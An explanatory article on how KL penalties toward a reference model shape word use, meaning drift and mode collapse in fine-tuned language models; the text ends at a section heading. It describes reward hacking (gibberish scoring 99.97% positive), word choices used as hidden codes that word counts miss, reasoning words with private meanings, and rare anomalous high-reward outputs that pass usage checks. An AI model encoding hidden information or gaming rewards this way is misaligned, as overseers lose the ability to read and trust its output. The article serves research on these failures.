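# How a KL penalty toward a reference model affects word use and meaning in fine-tuned language models

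## The KL penalty, the reference model and what counts as a change of meaning

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to a language model's training objective to keep its output close to that of an earlier version of the model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The earlier version, called the reference model, stays frozen while the new one, called the policy, is trained. The penalty became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned text predictors into assistants. Developers usually justify it by saying that without it, the policy drifts toward high-scoring text that no person would write. This doesn't settle whether the penalty also keeps words in their ordinary senses, since a policy might stay close to its reference and still use a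 few words in a private way, or move far from it and remain clear.

### Next-word probabilities and fine-tuning for reward

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or fragments of words; GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in several early experiments, has 50,257 of them. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts given a prompt, and whatever it has learned about how people use a word affects its output through these probabilities.

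A language model first gets its token probabilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of human text. Many developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of texts that show the desired behaviour, such as good answers to instructions. In both stages the model learns to imitate its training text. For example, it gives "mast" a high probability near "sail" because people often write the two words near each other.

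In fine-tuning for reward, the policy generates a response, a procedure scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between alternative responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program checks the response instead, for instance by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known answer.

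A reward score does not measure whether a response uses words in the ordinary way, so if two responses score the same, training on the reward alone does not favor the one in English. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a model trained without a KL penalty to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. The model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored on average as 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness in the output produced different gibberish with the same score.

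If training allows gibberish that scores well, it also allows a fluent, high-scoring sentence in which one word is used with a new meaning. The gibberish is easier to spot.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

Suppose that after "The meal was" a reference model gives "good" a probability of 0.9 and "delightful" 0.1, with no other word possible, and that fine-tuning has moved the policy to 0.5 for each. To get the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, take for each word the natural logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, weight it by the policy's probability, and add up:

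KL(policy‖reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. In the same example, KL(reference‖policy) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, although engineers often speak of "KL distance", as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook.

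KL(policy‖reference) is called reverse KL, and KL(reference‖policy) is called forward KL. The choice between them matters for vocabulary. If the reference gives "delightful" a 10% probability and the policy stops using it, the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. If the policy instead uses a word half the time that the reference gave a one-in-a-million chance, the reverse KL is more than 6 nats. Reverse KL is therefore small when a word disappears and large when the policy writes something the reference almost never would. Reward training mostly uses reverse KL, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes reverse KL toward an SFT model as the de facto standard.

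The full objective, which the training algorithm tries to make as large as possible, is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(policy‖reference)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy generates to it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E is the average over prompts and responses, and the divergence is also averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Suppose the reference model uses "delightful" 10% of the time and "good" the other 90%, and that "delightful" gets a reward of 1 and "good" gets 0. A policy that always picks "delightful" gets a reward of 1 at a divergence of ln(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats. With β at 0.1 its total is 0.77, far above the reference model's 0.1. With β at 1 its total is −1.30, and the best policy (the reference probabilities reweighted by the exponentiated reward) uses "delightful"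 only about 23% of the time. The reward can therefore determine a word's frequency almost entirely, even with a KL penalty in the objective, if β is small.

In practice, the program samples one response instead of summing over all possible ones. For each token, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty applies at each token and the reward model's score is added once, at the end. In the example, each "delightful" adds 1.61 nats to the penalty and each "good" subtracts 0.59, which averages to the 0.51 above. The penalty for a word depends on the text before it. For "delightful", it is small after "The meal was" and very large after "The capital of France is".

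Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for summaries of news articles. For their style tasks, they set a target divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β to reach it. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is roughly 0.4 per token, a little less than the shift from "good" to "delightful" repeated at every step, which leaves considerable room for a change of style. The KL penalty can also be used outside reward training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds it to SFT, where setting β to zero gives ordinary SFT.

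*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had already given both reasons. They also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style. This last purpose is the closest to a concern with language itself, but coherence is a weaker requirement than words keeping their senses, so if the penalty protects meaning in RLHF, it does so as a by-product.

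### Which model serves as the reference

"Default semantics" here means the usage and interpretation of words that the reference model learned from human text. It depends on which model the developers froze as the reference.

The reference model may be a pretrained one. For their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2 as pretrained on web pages, so the default was the mixed English of the web. For the style tasks, they first trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and froze the result. Staying close to that reference means writing in the style of novels, where words such as "court" and "charge" tend to appear near different words than they do on web pages.

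More often the reference is the SFT model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* it was a model trained on people's summaries of their own Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, it was a version of GPT-3 after supervised training. An SFT reference has a narrower default, which includes any odd usage it picked up from the example texts. If the people who wrote those texts overused "crucial", the penalty pulls the policy toward overusing it too. InstructGPT's objective also rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text, which pulled it toward general human writing while the KL penalty pulled it toward the example texts.

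The third possibility is a checkpoint of the policy itself. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long reasoning run in which the developers periodically reset the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy, so that the penalty would stabilize training without stopping improvement. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for these resets. A penalty toward the original model that is strong enough to preserve its good responses also limits how much the policy can improve, and a weaker penalty can let the policy lose those responses. With resets, the policy remains able to produce them and still reaches the optimum, provided that each stage of training solves its own problem accurately enough.

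Resetting the reference model lets word use drift far from the original model in small steps. Suppose the probability of "delightful" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, then to 0.6, then to 0.9, with a reset after each stage. The divergences at the three stages are 0.15, 0.19 and 0.23 nats. The final policy is 1.76 nats from the original model, but no term in the objective measures that distance, so the total drift has no limit. The original model in *Scaling Up RL* was itself a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. It had learned its reasoning style from another model's output, so even the first reference in that run was some way removed from human text.

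### From melodies to chatbots

The idea is older than large language models. KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for each departure from a prior way of behaving. It has roots in work by Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen, among others. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on data, froze a copy, and then trained the original further to maximise reward, with a penalty for diverging from the copy. Later accounts, including Lambert's, describe this as work on dialogue agents, but the paper's experiments were on melodies and on strings that encode molecules. The reward for melodies came from rules of music theory, which are an incomplete account of good music, and the frozen copy supplied what the rules left out.

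Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots. The reward combined signs that the person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment or laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the KL penalty, the bot asked a question at every turn, used the maximum number of tokens, and produced phrases like "where did you say to me?" With it, the bot wrote plausible sentences, but very often said it was glad, happy or sorry. Human raters rated the fluency of the unpenalised bot at 2.36 on a seven-point scale and that of the penalised versions between 3.24 and 3.73. These were small recurrent networks and none of them was very good, but the penalty kept their sentences recognisable as English without stopping the reward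 from influencing their choice of words.

Ziegler and colleagues took the method from both papers and applied it to GPT-2 with a reward model trained on human choices. The summarisation work and InstructGPT then adopted it, and *Tulu 3* kept the KL term when it replaced the reward model with a checking program. Lambert's textbook calls a KL term toward a reference model the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, but developers of reasoning models and agents often leave it out. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among the recipes without one. For TMax, an agent he helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also cites several groups that got better performance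 without a KL term.

### Frequency, context and interpretation

To say that fine-tuning "changed how a model uses a word" can mean several things, and they come apart easily.

A word may become more or less frequent without changing its meaning. If a restaurant tells its waiters to answer "absolutely" instead of "yes", customers hear "absolutely" more often, but it means what it always did. The cheerful chatbot of 2019 seems to be an example of this.

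The word may also start to appear in new contexts. "Curated" used to appear near "exhibition" and now also appears near "playlist" and "salad". Counting neighbouring words readily detects this change.

How people interpret a word can also change while its frequency and the contexts it appears in stay the same. Suppose a couple at a party have agreed that "did you feed the cat?" means "let's go home". They ask it no more often than other cat owners do, and at plausible moments, so the other guests misunderstand it. A language model's words may be interpreted by a human reader, by another model, or by the model itself as it continues the text. If a reasoning model writes "check" in its working and then continues as it would after "guess", the word has a private role there. A reader may interpret the word differently from how the model uses it in the continuation, and a study that looks at only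 one of these can miss the difference.

Theories of meaning disagree about whether a shift in context alone counts as a shift in meaning. For example, nurses in a hospital might gradually come to write "comfortable" only in the notes of patients who are dying. Each note is true, since the patient is not in pain. On a reference-based account, a word's meaning is what it stands for, so "comfortable" means what it did before and the staff have only learned to infer something further from it. On a use-based account, which goes back to Wittgenstein, a word's meaning lies in the part it plays in what people do, so the meaning of "comfortable" has changed in this hospital. The choice of theory matters less for the couple at the party, because the other guests come away with the wrong message on either view.

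Some technical definitions simply stipulate what counts as drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines language drift as the expected KL divergence of the model from human language, KL(human‖model). This is a forward KL in which human language takes the role that the reference model has in a penalty. Under that definition, the waiters' "absolutely" counts as drift, while the couple's code barely does. Reasoning models sometimes mix languages in their working, but bilingual people do too, and the paper leaves open how much of this mixing should count as drift.

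### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Human languages drift too. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of research on agents that learn to communicate, cites the linguist Edward Sapir's observation that such shifts accumulate in a particular direction rather than randomly. People in a community mostly change their language together, but when a model's language changes during training, its human readers' language doesn't change with it.

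*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) provides the most useful classification of what can go wrong. In its experiments, a speaker model describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one; both receive a reward if the listener succeeds. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, one speaker, fine-tuned for reward without a KL term, described a scene as "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. Semantic drift is a change in what words stand for. Another speaker produced "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground. The sentence is ordinary English, but "tree" had come to refer to the ground.

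Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the trained partners and a human take a message to mean, and the authors consider it the most severe of the three. In one version of the game, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene, and it chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess, yet the listener that had trained alongside the speaker picked correctly. The two had settled on some further meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or something about the brightness of the pixels. The caption was grammatical, true and written by a person, so a check on fluency or accuracy would not have caught the drift.

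## What the mathematics says the penalty preserves and what it lets change

A KL penalty compares the probabilities that two models give to a text. It has no term for how readers interpret the text, so it can preserve meaning only through those probabilities. How well it does so is partly a mathematical question, because the penalised objective has an exact solution and the penalty for each change of wording can be measured in nats.

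### The policy that maximises the objective

Write π for the policy and ref for the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ref(y))

Since r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm:

−β ln[π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The product ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values over all responses add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

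p*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖p*). The policy has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the objective is highest when π equals p*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this short proof of a result that was already well known.

Suppose that after "She was" the reference model gives "happy" a probability of 0.6, "glad" 0.3 and "elated" 0.1. The reward is 1 for "elated" and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of "elated" by exp(2), about 7.39, leaves the other two unchanged, and divides all three by their new sum, 1.64. The best policy therefore uses "happy" with probability 0.37, "glad" with 0.18 and "elated" with 0.45. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.41 nats. Subtracting the penalty of 0.20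 from the average reward of 0.45 leaves 0.25. A policy that always wrote "elated" would score −0.15 after the penalty, which is lower than the reference model's score of 0.1.

"Happy" is still twice as probable as "glad". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the general rule as a comparison of any two responses:

ln[p*(y₁)/p*(y₂)] = ln[ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

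If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds between the responses stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is the best protection the mathematics offers for ordinary usage. For example, when a program checks only the final answer to a sum, two correct solutions that differ only in using "so" or "therefore" keep the same relative odds. Because the rule applies to whole responses, it also preserves the contexts in which a word appears. Among equally rewarded texts, "curated" keeps the same neighboring words as before. The rule also preserves any odd habits of the reference model.

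A word can still become more common when the reward doesn't target it. Suppose the reference model writes "wait" in 10% of its solutions, and 60% of those solutions are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. Then 14% of the correct solutions contain "wait", so a policy that learned to produce only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, would use the word about 40% more often.

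Dymetman uses the term "filtered model" for the reference model restricted to correct responses. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, p* approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference model is −ln of the reference model's success rate. This is 2.3 nats if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 4.6 nats if it is right 1% of the time, regardless of response length. If a trained model has a divergence of 50 nats from a reference model that was right 10% of the time, correctness accounts for very little of that divergence.

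The formula also limits how much more probable any response can become under p*. With a 0-or-1 reward, the probability of a response, or of a group of responses, is at most its reference probability divided by the reference model's success rate. If the reference model succeeds 5% of the time, nothing becomes more than 20 times as probable, so a private shorthand that appeared in one response in a billion would appear in at most one in 50 million. The exact optimum therefore cannot contain a newly invented language unless the success rate is tiny. On a problem that the reference model solves once in a billion attempts, the limit is so high that it rules out nothing, and the few correct solutions might be strange.

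### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula for p* looks like Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and training as a search for the network closest to the posterior. On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence, and halving β has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice.

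Without a penalty, they argue, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, or on a single text if one scores above all others. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is a revised version of the original language model. They also describe a case of absolute evidence, in which a dialogue system must never curse. Texts with curses get a probability of zero and all other texts keep their old proportions, so the ban doesn't change how the system uses a word like "table".

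Korbak and colleagues then argue that the method works because it minimises a divergence, and that reward maximisation is incidental. Reward maximisation alone degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning do well. They admit that their view gives little guidance on choosing β. It also does not explain why reward in RLHF has been observed to rise roughly with the square root of the divergence.

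Other researchers doubted that the original distribution should be treated as a prior. They said a model should often give the answer that looks best, so a policy without randomness need not be a failure. A developer who wants varied answers can reward variety directly, and they considered staying close to web text a stopgap. In their view, the penalty's purpose is to keep the policy exploring and to slow its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate on its outputs. Some added that when training changes a model only a little, any method that limits the change will probably work. Treating the original distribution as a prior also fits less well when the model talks to a person or queries a search engine during training, since part of the text then comes from outside the model.

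The reply was that nobody has a perfect reward, and that human text can supply part of what the reward leaves out. This seems right for the senses of words. Hardly any reward function specifies how to use "nearly" or "presumably", and a reference model has learned both from an enormous number of examples. But this reasoning relies on the prior coming from human text, so it is weaker when the reference is a recent checkpoint of the policy.

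*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers it plausible but uncertain that training produces something like a posterior. Under this "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the fine-tuned model still predicts text, as if under an added condition that selects for high reward. But a pretrained model must be able to predict people who pursue goals, and training might turn the mechanism it uses for this into an agent that pursues reward. The formula for p* fixes only the probabilities of texts, so networks that compute them in quite different ways could satisfy it.

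### What particular changes of wording cost

Real training only approximates p*, so it helps to know how much specific departures from the reference model add to the KL divergence. Multiplying that increase, in nats, by β gives the reward gain needed to offset the penalty.

Changing the frequency of a rare word adds very little to the KL divergence. If a word appears once in 100,000 tokens and becomes 2.75 times as common, the divergence rises by about 0.01 nats per 1,000 tokens. (For a word of small probability p that becomes k times as common, the increase per token is close to p × (k ln k − k + 1).) The increase is about the same if the word can appear at only one place in every thousand tokens and its probability there rises from 1% to 2.75%. Even making the original word a hundred times as common adds only 3.6 nats per 1,000 tokens, whereas Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policy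 10 nats for 24 tokens. The reward needed is also small. By the log-odds rule, responses with the word become 2.75 times as likely, relative to those without it, if they score higher by about 1.01 × β. With β at 0.05, a reward model that slightly favored responses containing "delve" would be enough to make the word conspicuous.

Always choosing one of two equally likely synonyms adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence each time the choice comes up. Always choosing a word that the reference model gives a probability of 1% adds 4.6 nats.

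The same arithmetic gives the penalty for using words as a code. Suppose the reference model writes "happy" and "glad" equally often, whatever the weather. The policy learns to write "happy" when it is sunny and "glad" when it rains, and it rains half the time. Each word still appears in half of the messages, so counting words would not reveal the code. The penalty is 0.69 nats per message, which equals the one bit of information that the code carries. More generally, if the policy's word choice signals a fact that doesn't affect the reference model's word choice, the penalty is the information sent plus a term for any shift in the words' overall frequencies. With β at 0.05, the weather code lowers the reward by 0.035 per message. A partner who has to report the weather, and gets a reward of 1 for being right, gains 0.5 on average from knowing the code.

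The penalty is far larger when a model uses a word where people would not. In the work of Lazaridou and colleagues, for example, a speaker used "tree" for the ground. If a reference model given the picture assigned "tree" a probability of 1 in 10,000, each use would add 9.2 nats to the penalty, which would reduce the reward by 0.46 with β at 0.05. If the reference model were given only the text, "the tent is in the tree" would be an ordinary sentence and the penalty would be slight. How much the penalty discourages a new sense therefore depends on whether the reference model has the information that makes the new sense look wrong.

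A change in how words are interpreted does not affect the KL penalty unless the speaker's probabilities also change. For example, a listener may come to understand "Mike has a hat" as a remark about a yellow hat. If the speaker still chooses the caption as often as before and for the same pictures, the penalty stays the same. Something similar can happen inside one model. Suppose a reasoning model writes "check" where the reference model would also write it, then continues as if it had written "guess". The word "check" adds no penalty, and the later tokens add one only to the extent that the reference model would have continued differently.

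### Dropping a word and adopting one

The usual penalty, reverse KL, increases only slightly when the policy drops a word, because it weights each log ratio by the policy's probability, whereas forward KL weights it by the reference model's. The table gives the penalty, in nats, for changing one word's probability at a given point while the other words keep their relative odds.

| Change in the word's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
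|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 1% to 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% to 100% | 4.61 | infinite |
| 50% to 100% | 0.69 | infinite |

Under reverse KL, a policy could drop 50 words with a probability of 1% each and incur the same 0.69-nat penalty as for one forced choice between synonyms. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the standard terms, calling reverse KL "zero-forcing", because it drives some probabilities to zero, and forward KL "mass-covering". The paper uses a family of divergences that runs continuously from one to the other.

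*ARMOR* (2026) shows the asymmetry by tracking both divergences during training while varying β. A larger β reduced the reverse KL drastically, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately high. The paper attributes this to the policy having discarded reasoning paths that the reference model would have taken. Training logs normally report reverse KL, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model has kept its vocabulary.

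An obvious remedy is to penalise forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a reverse KL penalty settled on a single style of solution, whereas a forward KL penalty left several styles in use. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the usual explanation, that reverse KL seeks out one peak of a distribution and forward KL covers them all. In their view that holds when the model is too simple to match its target, and a flexible model can match a target with many peaks under either divergence. They derive the best policy for a forward KL penalty, which is

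β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, this gives "happy" 0.28, "glad" 0.14 and "elated" 0.59. "Happy" and "glad" keep their two-to-one odds, and "elated" gains even more than under reverse KL.

The two penalties differ more when β is small. At β = 0.01, "happy" has a probability of about 2 in 10⁴³ under the reverse KL penalty and 0.6% under the forward KL penalty. This may reconcile the two papers. A forward KL penalty leaves low-reward words and styles with enough probability for a reader to see them occasionally, but nearly all of the probability still goes to those with the highest reward.

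### Why the choice of words narrows

In mode collapse, a policy settles on one or a few of many good responses. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing this, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the claim as a formal result. However, the proof shows only that every response keeps a probability above zero under p*, which is a much weaker property than variety. A response can meet that condition and still be too improbable ever to appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

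Equal rewards avoid that problem but preserve whatever imbalance the reference model had. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most it was "1", which the original model already preferred. The optimum, p*, can explain a strong preference for "1", but it never favors the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so at least the runs that ended on "2" did not reach it. Equally rewarded wordings are guaranteed to keep their original odds relative to each other only at p*, and in practice a small β does little to keep training there.

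Dymetman's explanation is that a language model writes one token at a time and can easily learn to repeat a single correct response. Spreading probability over all correct responses in their reference proportions is much harder, because the choices at every branching point have to fit together. When β is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favors the repetitive policy.

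Dymetman demonstrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them. The six other correct sequences, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, get almost no probability in either case. A real language model is much more flexible, and Dymetman describes the conclusion as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

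*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. The KL penalty only counteracts the collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully for it to work. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing path-finding tasks. Output variety keeps falling without a penalty. Adding one preserves some of the original variety but lowers training accuracy.

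Several of these papers propose changing the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of unlikely good answers until the optimum gives every good answer the same probability. The added variety helps with a search for new drug molecules, one of their test cases, but only the KL penalty serves to preserve human usage. If "happy", "glad" and "elated" were all acceptable, the corrected reward would make them equally common, although people use "happy" far more than "elated".

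Lost variety is mainly a change in word frequency, but it can also affect what a reader learns from a word. Suppose a reference model describes middling essays as "fine", "decent" or "good" with equal probability, and strong ones always as "good". A policy that calls all of them "good" incurs a penalty of 1.1 nats for each middling essay and none for the strong ones. Each use of the word is still acceptable, but "good" no longer helps a reader tell whether an essay is middling or strong.

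### Drift and reward in RLVR

Unlike the work on variety, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* directly studies drift from human language. It measures this drift as the forward KL from an idealised distribution of human-written reasoning and answers. The paper proves three theorems, assuming that human language and all the models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

One theorem shows that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof models a training run as any sequence of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls. It uses a hypothetical policy that answers every question correctly, but always after the chain of thought that a human would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the reward, since the reward depends only on the answer, but the drift grows without limit. The theorem establishes that the reward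 does not prevent such a run, though the paper acknowledges that this is no reason to expect one.

The proof also depends heavily on its measure of drift, forward KL, which becomes infinite when a model stops producing things that people might say. If the imagined policy instead wrote one flawless textbook solution to each problem, the drift would still be infinite, because all the other solutions would have disappeared. Unlimited drift in this sense can therefore mean a complete loss of variety in a model that still writes perfectly clear English.

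The model of training contains no KL penalty, and adding one changes the result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any text's log probability is at most 1/β lower under the optimal fine-tuned model than under the reference model. At the exact optimum, the fine-tuned model can therefore drift from human language by at most 1/β nats more than the reference model does. This limit is 20 nats when β is 0.05 and 1,000 nats when β is 0.001. The 1,000-nat limit is too loose to be very reassuring, and neither limit applies if developers keep replacing the reference model.

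Under the theorem on SFT, drift has a finite upper limit, because SFT leaves the model no further from a fixed set of example texts than it was at the start, and that set is a fixed distance from human language. The theorem assumes that the source of the examples gives every possible text some probability. The limit can still be extremely large for long texts, because it includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in that source. SFT on examples full of private jargon would also teach the model that jargon.

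According to the remaining theorem, limiting drift limits reward. For any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. In the proof, the best possible policy always gives the right answer, so it assigns wrong answers zero probability, while human language assigns them more than zero. The forward KL between the two is therefore infinite, and any policy with finite drift could score a little better by moving toward the best possible one.

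This divergence can become infinite through changes to the wrong answers alone. Suppose people answer a question correctly 95% of the time, and a policy words its reasoning for each answer exactly as they do but gets the answer wrong only once in a million attempts. Its drift is 0.49 nats, rising to 1.18 nats at one error in a trillion. Drift goes to infinity only as the error rate goes to zero, and nobody reading the reasoning would notice anything unusual. The paper states that the change can be entirely in the answers, and that it has not established how steeply drift must rise with reward in practice. Its training runs provide evidence about how RLVR compares with SFT but do not test this theorem.

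The paper replies that on hard problems, where people mostly fail, human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. A policy that kept this reasoning but corrected the answers would write faulty arguments followed by correct conclusions, so its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean. This could happen, and it would resemble the private use of "check". But some people do solve hard problems in ordinary words, and a policy can instead learn to write like them more often.

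Under the usual penalty, the filtered model earns full reward at a finite reverse KL, equal to −ln of the reference model's success rate. By Dymetman's formulas, raising a model's success rate from 10% to 90% takes at least 1.76 nats, and raising it to 100% takes 2.30. A cap below 2.30 nats therefore limits the reward, so a weaker form of the theorem's conclusion still holds. A higher cap need not reduce the reward if the network can represent the filtered model and training can find it. The theorem does not show that capable models must become hard to read.

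### Rewards with heavy tails

Everything so far assumes that Z, the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, is finite. This is always true if rewards have an upper limit. Without one, Z can be infinite, and then no best policy exists.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, so extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

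If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose that for large t, the share of reference responses scoring above t is 1/t². One response in 100 million then scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand times, and otherwise matches the reference model, raises its average reward by about 20 with a divergence of 0.01 nats. A policy that instead produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. When the extreme scores come from errors in the reward and the true value is light-tailed, the policy's responses are on average hardly better than the reference model's.

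Such a policy would pass almost any check on its use of words. Its vocabulary, the contexts in which it uses words, and its average divergence would all look normal, because at least 999 in every 1,000 responses would be normal. The strange text that earned the extreme scores would appear only in the rest.

The result depends on the heavy tail. With light-tailed rewards, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policies achieve ever higher true value as β falls. Kwa and colleagues think this independence probably fails in practice. They also stress that their result shows only that bad low-divergence policies exist. Which policy a developer gets depends on how training proceeds.

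They tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random token sequences and on text from a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score very highly. A policy that produced the best of these in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.026 in reward. With these reward models, rare strange text would therefore add too little reward to make up for the penalty. A reward of 0 or 1 for a correct answer rules out the heavy-tailed case, since no response can score above 1.

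## Experiments in which agents are rewarded for communicating

Changes in word meaning are hard to detect from a chatbot's output, because nobody has a record of what each word was meant to stand for. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups avoided this problem by training small neural networks to play communication games. One network, the speaker, sees something and sends a message about it. Another, the listener, acts on the message, and both receive a reward if the action is right. The researchers know what the speaker saw, so they can check whether its words match it.

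Havrylov and Titov's *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) introduced the KL penalty to these games. A speaker network received a photograph and sent up to 14 words to a listener network, which had to pick that photograph out of 128. Neither network had been trained on English beforehand. To make the messages resemble English, they added a penalty for diverging from a language model trained on ordinary text. They called this a weak form of grounding because "red" might still not refer to red. The language model did not receive the photograph, so it gave "a red bus" the same probability whether the picture showed a bus or a dog.

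### Word meanings in the Lewis game

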